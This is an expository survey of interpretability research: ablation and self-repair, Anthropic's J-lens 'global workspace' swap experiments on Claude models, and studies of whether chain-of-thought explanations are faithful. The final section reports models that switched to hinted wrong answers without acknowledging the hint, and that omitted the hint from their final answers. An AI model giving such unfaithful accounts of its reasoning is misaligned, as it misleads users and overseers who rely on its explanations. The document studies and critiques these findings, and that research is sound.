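Zeroing a unit can make it seem more important than it is. It can also make the unit seem less important, because other parts of the model may compensate for the loss within the same run. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect, a name introduced in a 2023 study. Hanna and colleagues describe how parts that seem unimportant to a task can take on new roles when an ablation removes the parts that normally perform it.

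Suppose attention head A normally adds 3 to the correct answer's lead and a later head, B, adds nothing. When an experimenter removes A, B receives a different input and adds 2. The lead falls only from 3 to 2, so the model still answers correctly and A seems to matter little. The experimenter can measure A's full contribution by removing A while holding B's output at its original value of zero, which reduces the lead to 0.

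Removing A while holding B at its original output also distinguishes self-repair from simple duplication. If B had been adding 2 all along, the lead would then be 2.

Larger models seem harder to damage, which would fit either explanation. Roll and colleagues found that removing a component from a single layer of a model with 7 billion parameters caused no detectable symptoms. When they set 25% of the weights in one feed-forward matrix to zero in several layers at once, 41% of the outputs contained repetition loops. Damaging one of the attention matrices produced loops in only about 2%. Testing only one layer at a time would have suggested that the model needed neither matrix.

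Self-repair is a particular problem for claims that reasoning does not depend on perception. If an experimenter removes the heads that carry visual information and the model's reasoning stays the same, other heads may have carried the information instead. A probe could check whether later layers still contained it. Zeroing the heads can also cause abnormal activity, which might disrupt the reasoning and make it seem to depend on the image even if it does not.

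### Perception and reasoning in different layers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bring Reason to Vision*, merged the weights of vision-language models with those of text-only models, which improved the vision-language models' reasoning without further training. They then used the merged models to study which layers perception and reasoning depend on. Perception depended mostly on the early layers and reasoning mostly on the middle and late ones. After merging, all layers contributed to reasoning, while the distribution of perception across layers hardly changed.

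This suggests that experimenters can alter how a model reasons without much affecting where it processes images. It also means that the design does not fix where reasoning happens, and that the early layers of a merged model serve both image processing and reasoning. If one ability lies "mostly" in some layers, damaging those layers may or may not spare the other ability.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) uses different interventions to locate perception and reasoning. For perception, it swaps the vectors that represent the image. For reasoning, it sets the output of one layer at a time to zero and looks for the layers that the model needs for multi-step problems. This amounts to skipping the layer, since each layer adds its output to a running total, and it is less drastic than zeroing the total itself.

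Results from two different interventions cannot form a double dissociation, because any difference found between perception and reasoning could be due to the difference between swapping and skipping. The image swap has another weakness. If it has no effect in a late layer, the model may already have copied the relevant visual information from the image positions to the text positions, and later layers could still be interpreting it. The study calls these tests "causal probes rather than explanatory models of internal computation".

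It also exchanges layers between two versions of a model, one of which had gone through reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). It divides the 28 layers into an early, a middle and a late block, and copies all the weights in a block from one version to the other. This avoids zeros, and because the versions share a training history, the transplanted layers are likely to receive inputs close to those they received in training. The exchange could serve as a crossed test if the experimenters measured both perception and reasoning after each one.

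The choice of tasks would also matter, because reasoning about a picture requires perceiving it, so damage to perception should lower scores on both perception and reasoning tasks. One way to separate the two is to give the model the same problem as a written description. The scores below are invented, for a model that gets about 90% on every task when intact.

| | Report a detail in the picture | Solve a problem from the picture | Solve it from a description |
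|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers damaged | 40% | 30% | 88% |
| Late layers damaged | 86% | 35% | 42% |

The outer columns form a double dissociation. An experimenter who tested reasoning only with pictures would miss it, because both kinds of damage ruin the scores in the middle column. In a real model, the early layers also process the words of the description, so a result this clean may be hard to obtain. Jamaa and colleagues zeroed the units that responded most to hard sums in five vision-language models. Scores on visual mathematics problems did not fall significantly more than after control lesions.

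Even these invented scores would be evidence that the model's reasoning about a picture depends on what it perceives. In the middle column, the damage spared reasoning from a description but disrupted reasoning from the picture.

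## Swapping the contents a model can report

While ablation can show that a model depends on some part of its activity, a swap can show what the model uses that activity for, because it predicts a particular new answer. Suppose a model has read a Spanish passage, and experimenters replace "Spanish" with "French" in its internal activity. If the model then names Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language, it has used the new content rather than just got worse at the task. By making the same swap before several tasks, experimenters can find out which tasks depend on that content.

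In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic swapped the contents that Claude models, mostly Sonnet 4.5, can report. They argue that a model can report and reason with only a small part of its internal activity, which they call the J-space, and that the model does many routine tasks without using the J-space.

### From internal activity to words

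A model's activity may represent "Spanish" even when the model is not about to write the word. Gurnee and colleagues built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find such contents by measuring how a model's activity affects the words it might write later.

They start with the vector *h*(*t*) at one layer and one position *t* in a text. They calculate how a tiny change to this vector would change *f*(*t*′), the vector at the end of the model, at the same position and at every later one. (In practice they usually stop one layer short of the end.) The table of all these rates of change is a Jacobian. They then average it over 1,000 stretches of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long:

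*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), over all texts, all positions *t* and all *t*′ ≥ *t*

To read a vector *h* from that layer, they multiply it by *J* and apply the model's own output step:

Word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* · *h*))

Here norm rescales the vector, *W* gives every token a score, and softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to one. The logit lens, which the blue-banana study used, leaves out *J*. Using it therefore means assuming that every layer encodes words the way the final layer does, so it works poorly in earlier layers.

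The average matters because a change can raise a word's score in one text for reasons specific to that text. Suppose a small push in one direction raises the score for "French" by 0.6 in one text and lowers it by 0.3 in each of two others. The average effect is zero, so the lens does not detect it. A direction that adds 0.2 in all three texts has a weaker effect in the first, but the lens detects it.

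Each token has its own J-lens vector, the direction that promotes that token on average. There are more tokens than entries in each vector, so these directions together could describe almost any activity. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the activity that a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, can make up when added in positive amounts. The J-space never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in a layer's activity, and it had meaningful contents only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

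Those contents can be quite different from what the model is writing. When Sonnet 4.5 had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

### Exchanging one word for another

To swap two words, Gurnee and colleagues measure how much of each word's J-lens vector is present and exchange the amounts. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the two vectors and *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the amounts, then:

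*h*′ = *h* + (*c*₂ − *c*₁)*v*₁ + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)*v*₂

If a vector contains 5 units of "soccer" and 1 of "rugby", the swap takes away 4 units of "soccer" and adds 4 of "rugby". Everything unrelated to those two directions stays the same. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, it said "Soccer", but after this swap it said "Rugby".

Activity outside the J-space that also encodes the sport might control the answer just as well. To check, Gurnee and colleagues recorded the model's activity after requests such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each resulting vector into its best approximation from 16 J-lens vectors and the remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. They then repeated the swaps in 14 categories, making every change equally large, and counted how often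 the new word entered the model's top five answers.

| What the researchers swapped | New word in the top five |
|---|---|
| The two words' J-lens vectors | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| The remainder | 5% |

The remainder might still have caused a few reports by changing the J-space in later layers. When the researchers held the relevant J-space contents at their original values, the remainder's effect fell to zero.

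These results are less surprising than they look, because Gurnee and colleagues built the J-lens vector for "rugby" from whatever makes the model more likely to write "rugby". Adding that vector should promote the word even if the model doesn't connect it with having thought of a sport. The remainder lacks the directions that best promote words, so it was likely to do worse. The experiment is good evidence that the lens works, but weaker evidence that the model has a special store of reportable contents.

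### Effects that the definition does not guarantee

The link to reasoning is more informative because the swapped-in word never appears in the answer. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" in the model's middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the answer to "6". Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

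Using 90 questions, Gurnee and colleagues also split these unspoken steps into a J-space part and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer as predicted on 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so on 28%. When they held the relevant J-space contents fixed, swapping the remainder produced the predicted change on 6% of trials, so most of the remainder's effect passed through the J-space.

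Swaps of the unspoken step, here the animal, took effect earlier than swaps of the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that later layers used the animal to work out the number. If the vector for "ant" already contained some "6", so that the swap supplied the answer directly, then swapping "ant" for "spider" and swapping "6" for "8" should have worked in the same layers.

Neel Nanda, who leads a language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considers a similar objection in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a set of responses invited by Anthropic. The objection is that a model might represent something like general Frenchness and add "capital city" to get Paris, without first identifying the country. Nanda thinks the difference in timing makes this unlikely. He also reproduced the study's core claims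 in another company's model, Qwen 3.6 27B, which gives the main finding useful independent support. But on some of the questions he examined there, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the unspoken step, so the objection remains open for those questions.

### Writing Spanish while calling it French

The language experiment tests directly whether a model can use information without the contents it reports from. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages whose language was obvious but never named, followed by different tasks. They swapped the language's J-lens vector for another language's while the model processed the question. For a Spanish passage and a swap to French, the results were:

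| Task | Normal response | Response after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether the language changes partway through | Yes | Yes |

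For the last task, the researchers inserted a French sentence into the Spanish passage. If the model was treating the whole passage as French, it should have detected no change.

The pattern held across eight passages. On nearly every trial, the language the model named and the answers that depended on it matched the swapped-in language, while the swap had little effect on continuation or the detection of a change. The lens showed the language's name about equally often in all the tasks, so the name was present even during continuation.

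The experimenters applied the swap only to the question, not to the passage. To write the next sentence, the model could attend directly to the original Spanish words, and then to the Spanish it had just written. It may have continued in Spanish because most of the evidence for Spanish was still there. The result therefore doesn't establish that the model has an automatic process for writing Spanish and a separate one for knowing that it is Spanish. Swapping the language at every position, including those the model writes, would test whether the remaining evidence explains the result.

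The tasks also differ in how much evidence they give the model. Every word of the passage is a reason to continue in Spanish, whereas naming the language is a single choice. A disturbance just large enough to change that choice might be far too small to change the language of a whole sentence. The result could therefore be a resource artefact, though the specific wrong answers show that the swap did more than make the harder tasks fail.

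With eight passages, a small effect on continuation would also be easy to miss. Even if all eight continuations had stayed in Spanish, that would not rule out an effect, because a swap that changed the language 31% of the time would produce the same result about one time in twenty.

### Counting characters without a number

The second experiment avoids the problem of an untouched passage. Text often has line breaks after roughly the same number of characters, so a model continuing it has to track line length to put the next break in the right place. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 multi-line passages and asked it to continue the text, state the number of characters per line, or give the first letter of that number. This time they swapped numbers at every position, replacing each number in the forties with the corresponding one in the sixties.

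In the researchers' main example, the model continued the passage with line breaks in about the right place, and the lens found no numbers in the prompt. The swap did not move the line break. When they asked for the line length, the lens found numbers at 20 positions, and the model answered "46" before the swap and "65" after it. When they asked for the first letter, the lens found numbers at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". The results were similar across 11 passages.

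The "S" is especially helpful because the model never writes the number. The swap must have changed a quantity that the model then used to find a letter, so it cannot have only made the model more likely to say "sixty-five".

The swap's failure to move the line break is weaker evidence. A swap exchanges the amounts of two vectors, so it changes almost nothing when both amounts are close to zero. Because the lens had found no numbers during continuation, the swap was unlikely to have any effect. The stronger evidence is that the model placed its line breaks correctly when the lens found no numbers, although the lens did find numbers in the same passages when the question required them.

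The model might also be using different information in the two tasks. When breaking a line, it might track the space left instead of the number of characters so far. Schmidt's rule for studies of unconscious perception was that both measures should concern the same feature of the stimulus, and it is hard to be sure that they do here. Still, the model clearly used information about line length that was not in a form tied to number words. In the terms used for the X-ray model, it had encoded and used the information, and asking about the line length produced a form it could report.

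### Is there a reverse case?

These are single dissociations, because the swaps changed what the model reported but not its routine use of the information. Gurnee and colleagues describe no intervention that did the reverse, changing how a model used information automatically while its report stayed correct.

Other interventions supported the same conclusion as the swaps. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of attention heads that seemed most specialised in passing J-space contents from one position to another, and set their output to zero. When the researchers inserted a concept into the model's activity, the model then identified it on only 9% of trials, down from 54%. The model's most likely next token changed at just 5% of positions, compared with 2% when they zeroed random heads.

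The simplest explanation is that both tasks use the same information and reporting requires an extra step. The model might recognise Spanish once, use that directly to write the next sentence, and copy it into the J-space when asked to name the language. Interfering with the copy would then change only the report, just as a single route into memory predicts H.M.'s pattern. This is close to Gurnee and colleagues' account, in which the same information is available in every task but only some tasks use it through the J-space. Their results therefore do not show that perceiving and reporting have separate sources.

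They did find something like a double dissociation between two internal measurements. In one test, they showed Sonnet 4.5 JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was Python. The word "python" became much more prominent in the J-space, but a probe that responded to real Python code hardly moved. They tested 24 examples in each of four categories, and in some categories the opposite also happened. For example, a sentence in the past tense moved a tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the list of words in the J-space.

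Both measurements, though, are of the model's internals, not its behavior. The researchers had also removed the J-space part of the activity from the probe, which made the two measurements less likely to change together.

A behavioural test would be fairly easy to design with Gurnee and colleagues' methods. Experimenters could replace the remainder of the "Spanish" concept with that of "French" at every position, while holding the J-space contents at their original values. If the model continued in French but still called the passage Spanish, that result would supply the missing half of the double dissociation. Gurnee and colleagues used this method on reports and two-step questions but do not describe using it on continuation.

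### Removing the most active contents

Gurnee and colleagues also tried a much broader intervention. At each position, they removed the model's activity along the ten most active J-lens vectors, over a narrow, medium or wide band of layers. They left alone the vectors for any tokens among the intact model's top ten predictions for the next token, so that the model could still write its answer.

This deleted only part of the J-space, because about 25 vectors are typically active at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes it as deleting the J-space entirely.

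The researchers tested the damaged model on fourteen tasks. Even the widest ablation had almost no effect on its ability to answer multiple-choice exam questions, judge sentiment or grammar, pick the odd one out, or find an answer in a given text. Its performance on two-step questions dropped to near zero. Its performance on trivia questions, analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and a simple cipher fell well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5.

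Gurnee and colleagues see a division between automatic tasks and those that require a model to form an idea of the context and use it flexibly. But a simpler division is also possible, because in each spared task the model picks from a few options or copies words in front of it, while the impaired tasks mostly require it to produce its own words. For example, exam questions and trivia questions both test knowledge, but only the trivia scores fell sharply. Recognising an answer is usually easier than recalling one, so this difference could be another resource artefact.

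The exception for upcoming tokens may also have contributed, because it protected words the model was about to write but not words it planned to write several tokens later. When the model starts the second line of a couplet, the lens can show the rhyme it has planned. The ablation could therefore have removed a sonnet's planned rhymes even if writing sonnets required no flexible reasoning.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, the ablation hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model was writing down what it would otherwise have had to hold in its J-space. If so, the written steps helped produce the answer, as in the chain arrangement.

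The exception for likely next tokens makes this harder to judge. When a model is about to write "21" as a step, "21" is among its likely next tokens, so the ablation leaves that vector alone. A model that answers directly may need 21 without being about to write it, and then the ablation removes the vector. The ablation was therefore milder for the model that wrote its steps. A more direct test of what the text contributed would be to change a number in the written steps during the ablation and check whether the answer changed to match.

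### Naming a country and avoiding it

The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of consciousness that the paper's title refers to, suggested several further experiments to the Anthropic team. They write in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that one idea came from the exclusion task, in which G.Y. had to choose the place where a pattern had *not* appeared.

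Gurnee and colleagues wrote sentences that implied something without naming it, such as one about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. They asked the model to name either the country or a different one. They kept the 63 items on which it did both reliably, and removed the J-lens vector for the implied answer from either the early or the late layers of the J-space.

| Layers ablated | Naming "France" | Avoiding "France" |
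|---|---|---|
| Early | About as good as before | About five times as many failures |
| Late | Worse | Fewer failures |

Removing as much of another concept in the same category increased the failures only slightly, so the effect was largely specific to the implied concept.

These results meet the criteria for a double dissociation, including the stricter test of comparing the two lesions on each task. The model is better at naming after early ablation than after late ablation, and better at avoiding after late ablation than after early. But the proof that a single resource can't produce this pattern assumes that more of the resource never makes a score worse. Here, a stronger tendency to say "France" helps with naming and hurts avoiding. If early ablation strengthens this tendency and late ablation weakens it, that would produce the results in the table. Naming was already close to perfect,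 so it had little room to improve.

Removing the vector for "France" in the early layers made the model more likely to say "France" when told not to, whereas removing it in the late layers made the model less likely to say the word, as expected. The early result suggests that the model needs an early record of the word to avoid it.

It is less clear whether the model names the country without using this record. Later layers might infer "France" again from the croissants and the Louvre, a form of self-repair. Removing the vector from the late layers too would not settle the question, because removing it there interferes with saying the word at all. Asking for the country's first letter would come closer to separating knowing the answer from saying it.

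### When a patch works for the wrong reason

All the swaps rely on the idea that if changing some activity changes the answer, the model normally uses that activity to produce it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed how this can go wrong. (Nanda is the same researcher who replicated the J-lens results.)

A made-up example shows the problem. Suppose that three entries of a vector bear on a question about language. Entry *a* is 1 for Spanish and −1 for French, but no later layer uses it. Entry *b* could affect the answer, but in normal runs it is always 0. Entry *c* is 1 for Spanish and −1 for French, and the model does use it:

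Lead of "Spanish" over "French" = *c* + 2*b*

An experimenter tests a direction that combines *a* and *b* equally by replacing its value in a Spanish run with its value from a French run. This lowers both entries by 1, so *b* goes from 0 to −1 and the lead from 1 to −1. The model now answers "French", but the patch worked through *b*, which has no role in a normal run. The experimenter could wrongly conclude that this direction is where the model stores the language.

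Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disputed this in a published reply. They argued that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also count some good explanations as illusions, and that the cases Makelov and colleagues had found in practice came from how they trained and evaluated their patches.

A J-lens vector would not contain *a*, because changing *a* doesn't affect any word, but it would contain twice as much of *b* as of *c*. Replacing the Spanish value along that direction with the French one lowers *c* by 0.4 and *b* by 0.8. The lead again goes from 1 to −1, but four fifths of the change comes through *b*, the idle entry. A J-lens swap may therefore correctly identify a direction that carries the language but exaggerate how much the model normally depends on it.

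Gurnee and colleagues reduced this risk in one case by using values from the model's own runs. Opus 4.5 had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers. The researchers then changed each number without using the lens, by adding the average difference in activity between problems with different values at that step. Changing 21 altered the answer at about 71% of the model's depth, changing 42 at about 79%, and changing 49 only in the last few layers. This matches what the lens had shown, though the test covered only one calculation.

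Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that almost any model can be made to fit any algorithm if the map from the model's activity to the algorithm's steps can be as complex as the researcher likes. Their maps even fitted language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

The J-lens has much less freedom than that. Gurnee and colleagues calculated it from general text, with one fixed table of numbers per layer, and did not adjust it to make the swaps succeed. But they chose which layers, positions and words to change, and sometimes how strongly to change them.

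The opposite error, missing something the model uses, matters more for claims that a task does not need the J-space. In a test with 16 kinds of question, such as what a country's capital is, the researchers swapped one country, month, animal or number for another. The predicted answer ranked first in 42 of 48 trials with countries, but in none of the 48 with numbers unless the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

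The lens also has vectors only for single tokens. It showed "photosynthesis" as the fragment "phot", and swaps between Tchaikovsky and Beethoven worked only with a variant that Gurnee and colleagues built for longer words. A model's record of "pneumothorax" might be hard to find for the same reason, and the squiggles in the shape-matching study had no names that the lens could show. Nanda expects errors in the vectors to matter more for interventions than for reading a model's activity, since an ablation removes only part of a concept and the errors disturb other things.

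### One store or many?

The paper's title comes from global workspace theory. According to this theory, the brain's specialised processes share information through a small common store, and people are conscious of whatever enters it. If models had such a store, that would be a better reason than any single swap to treat reporting as a distinct system.

Dehaene and Naccache call the paper a landmark and describe the swap as an experiment that "remains a dream for neuroscientists". But they list several differences from the human workspace. Loops of activity sustain the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers in one direction, which they call a key difference. Their theory predicts neurons dedicated to the workspace, but the J-space is spread over units that carry other contents too. They add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of events, and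 probably a very different sense of self. Finally, they question whether information enters the J-space suddenly and completely, as it does in the human workspace, and whether the J-space holds as little at once.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether content enters the J-space suddenly and how much the J-space can hold. They blended the input for two countries in varying proportions and found that from about 38% of the way through the layers, the model's activity mostly settled on one country or the other. This switch happened sooner and more sharply in the J-space but was not unique to it, since the rest of the activity eventually switched too. When they gave the model lists of unrelated words, about six were present in the J-space at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. These counts are closer to human limits than 25 active vectors would suggest.

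Dehaene and Naccache also proposed a test involving gaps in time. If "violin" at the start of a sequence always means "river" at the end, a model has to keep track of the first word through whatever comes between them. They report preliminary results in which ablating the J-space impaired the model's completions when the gap was long, but not when the two words were adjacent. Longer gaps are presumably harder, so this test also needs a control for difficulty.

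Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues, most of them at Eleos AI Research, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three claims that the word "workspace" can conflate. The first is that some of a model's internal contents are available for report and flexible reasoning. They think the paper provides strong evidence for this. The second is that these contents form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters the stream and what the stream affects. They see signs of this but are not convinced. The third is that the stream connects specialised modules in the way the theory describes. The paper does not claim to have shown this.

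They doubt the second claim because of how Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space. A search for activity that affects many future words will find activity with wide effects. The contents used in arithmetic and those used in storytelling might reach the model's words by separate mechanisms and have little else in common. A swap that changes a report would then be evidence about that kind of content, but not about a general system for reporting.

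Nanda is convinced that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results and that the J-lens gives useful, if imperfect, access to it. He takes no strong position on whether it resembles a global workspace. He expects such a memory because a concept that many parts of a model produce and use is most useful in a standard form that all of them can use. By the same reasoning, a task might bypass this memory if only one part produces the concept and only one other part uses it, as may happen with line length. The two parts can then share a private form that the lens would not find.

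## Checking stated reasoning against the computation that produced the answer

Suppose an X-ray model answers "yes, there is a nodule" mainly because a note in the prompt says that a senior radiologist suspects one. If its explanation leaves out the note, it omits a cause. If the explanation attributes the answer to a shadow in the lower lobe, it gives a false cause. The explanation's steps may also have no effect on the answer, which would then have been the same whatever they were.

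These failures can occur separately. The model might mention the note and then write a page of analysis that has no effect on the answer. Or it might omit the note but write steps that do affect the answer, because the note led it to misjudge a measurement and it based the answer on that measurement. Researchers often call all of these explanations "unfaithful", so a rate of unfaithfulness means little unless the reader knows which failure the experiment could detect.

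### Hints that change the answer

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that hints, such as an answer supposedly suggested by an expert, often influenced models' answers even though their chains of thought never mentioned the hints. The same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short or corrupted Claude models' chains of thought and found that the effect on the answers varied a lot by task.

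Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put hints into multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. They found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young then ran a similar test on 12 open models, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. For example, one hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another to an earlier choice by the model itself. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether the chain of thought showed that the answer depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three other models.

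| Model | Acknowledged the hint, judged by Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged the hint, second method |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The results depend almost as much on the judging method as on the model. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 by the second method and seventh by the first. For the professor hint, the overall rates were 97.3% and 53.9%. They probably differ because a keyword search counts any mention of the professor, even if the model then claims it worked out the answer independently. Young suggests that DeepSeek-R1 did so much better than in the earlier study because the new hints were more explicit, the judge was more lenient, or the model had changed.

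The results also depend on which text the experimenters read. In a cruder keyword count, Young found a mention of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. Of 10,506 cases, 55.4% mentioned the hint only in the chain of thought, and 0.5% only in the final answer. Young thinks the models suppress mention of the hint in their final answers. But the prompt asked them to select one answer, and a short reply may leave out reasons of every kind. Asking the models afterwards why they chose that answer would be a better test of suppression.

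The gap matters in practice because users often see only the final answer. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their reasoning models' raw chains of thought.

### A false sentence in the model's own reasoning

Hint experiments detect causes of an answer that the stated reasoning omits. Testing whether the written steps affect the answer requires changing them. In *Seeing Is Not Checking*, Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026) tested ten vision-language models on 3,000 questions about photographs, charts and pictures of maths problems. They began the model's chain of thought with one false sentence about the image and let the model continue. Kimi-VL-A3B, for example, could identify a cap as black, but answered "red" after the false sentence.

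The test included only questions that a model answered correctly without an added opening sentence. On photographs, after a false opening sentence, the models still answered correctly 49.8% of the time on average and gave the answer the sentence implied 46.0% of the time. Even when a model's confidence in the right answer had been above 99%, it recovered only 47.5% of the time, so uncertainty about the image does not explain the errors. A neutral opening sentence lowered accuracy only slightly.

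Lyu and colleagues then replaced the photographs with written descriptions that contained the true fact.

| Model | Recovered with the photograph | Recovered with the description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 85% | 99% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 59% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 95% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 20% | 88% |
| Average of ten models | 50% | 86% |

Comparing a sentence with another sentence is presumably easier than comparing it with a picture, so this gap may be a resource artefact, caused only by the difference in difficulty. It is more certain that the text affected the answer, as in the experiments that swapped images during reasoning, and so was not just a by-product.

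The false sentence shows how text can affect a model's answer when it contradicts the image. It does not show that a model's own sentences normally determine its answers, because when a model correctly writes that the cap is black, the text and the image agree, and the answer could come from either.

### Which steps do any work?

Most chains of thought contain many steps, and some may matter far more than others. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of each step by how much it changed the chance of the model's eventual answer:

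Advantage of a step = Pr(same answer | text including the step) − Pr(same answer | text before the step)

They estimated these chances by having the model finish its reasoning about 50 times from each point. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first time, the chance of its eventual answer did not change. The second time, it found a wrong sign in a coordinate, and the chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

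Such steps were rare. In Qwen3-1.7B without its thinking mode, only 1.8% of steps clearly changed the chance by more than 10 percentage points. Almost all responses to hard competition problems contained at least one such step, but fewer responses to easier problems did. Other language models were poor at identifying the important steps from the text alone. Training helped, especially for responses that ended in a wrong answer.

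A step with no advantage may still be necessary. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that evaluates a logical expression and always gets each part right. Writing down one part does not change the model's chance of success, which was already close to 100%, but the answer depends on that part.

The same point weakens one of Du and colleagues' conclusions. With thinking mode on, the share of responses that were likely to be right from the first step onwards rose from 24% to 61%, and they infer that these problems were "effectively solved before the response begins". But they measured the chance of success by letting the model write out the rest of its reasoning. The model may still have needed that writing to solve the problem, just as a student who always gets long division right on paper may need the paper to do it.

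Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in a step and asked the model for its final answer immediately. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too:

Score = ½ × (effect with earlier steps intact + effect with earlier steps changed)

Each effect is the absolute change in the model's confidence in its original answer. Suppose a step repeats an earlier result. With the earlier steps intact, changing the repeated step might lower confidence only from 0.95 to 0.94. With the earlier numbers changed, the repeated step is the only correct source of the result, and changing it might lower confidence from 0.60 to 0.20. The score is the average of the two effects, (0.01 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.205, so a step can score well above zero even when its result also appears earlier.

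Zhao and colleagues call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On the MATH problems, these made up nearly 60% of the steps in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B.

These figures may be too high, because asking for the answer immediately understates how much early steps matter. An early step might supply a number that the model needs ten steps later. If the model cannot finish the problem without writing more, its immediate answer will probably be wrong with or without that number, so the step will score close to zero. Later steps did score higher on average, which is consistent with this explanation.

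Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while deleting high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. But the remaining steps may already have contained the results of the deleted ones. A training experiment is more convincing because the model had to write the shorter reasoning itself. After training on shortened chains of thought, Nemotron3-Nano-30B used 488 tokens per MATH problem instead of 732, a reduction of one third (the paper incorrectly reports 66%). Its accuracy stayed at 88%, so it did not need the extra text to solve these problems equally well.

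A model can acknowledge a hint even when the reasoning steps around it don't affect its answer. Du and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B moral dilemmas with and without a suggested verdict. The share of responses with at least one step that clearly affected the answer was 58% without the suggestion and 15% with it.

### Removing one object from a picture

For vision-language models, experimenters can also change the input and check whether the explanation mentions what affected the answer. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) describes such a test of eight models. The researchers used an image editor to remove one object, such as a backpack, from about 3,400 pictures, creating more than 5,000 test cases, and measured how much each model's answer probabilities changed. If "yes" fell from 0.9 to 0.6 and "no" rose from 0.1 to 0.4, the shift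 was 0.3. Another model then checked whether the explanations mentioned the object.

The explanations sometimes left out an object whose removal had shifted the answer a lot, and mentioned one whose removal had barely shifted it. Explanations written after the answer matched these shifts more closely than chains of thought written before it, even though only the chains of thought could have helped produce the answer. This may be because a model describing a scene step by step lists many objects, relevant or not.

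The same study also reports a simpler score, which counts a failure only when removing the object changes the answer and the explanation omits the object. Many models scored close to perfect, but this is not very informative. If removing the object changes the answer in 5% of the pictures, a model that never mentions the object still scores 95%.

The test is better at detecting when an explanation omits a cause than when it gives a false one. An explanation can mention a backpack without claiming that it affected the answer, and the test would count that as a success. The edits were also imperfect, although people who checked a sample judged that the right object had disappeared 93.3% of the time. Passing pictures through the editor without removing anything shifted the answers less than removing an object did.

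### How a model adds 36 and 59

To show that an explanation gives a false cause, researchers need to know the real one. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They broke the model's activity down into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They also worked out which features strengthened which others.

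The model used two paths at once. One estimated that a number near 36 plus a number near 60 is about 92. The other computed only the last digit of the sum, which is 5 because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If the rough path puts the sum from 88 to 97, for example, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

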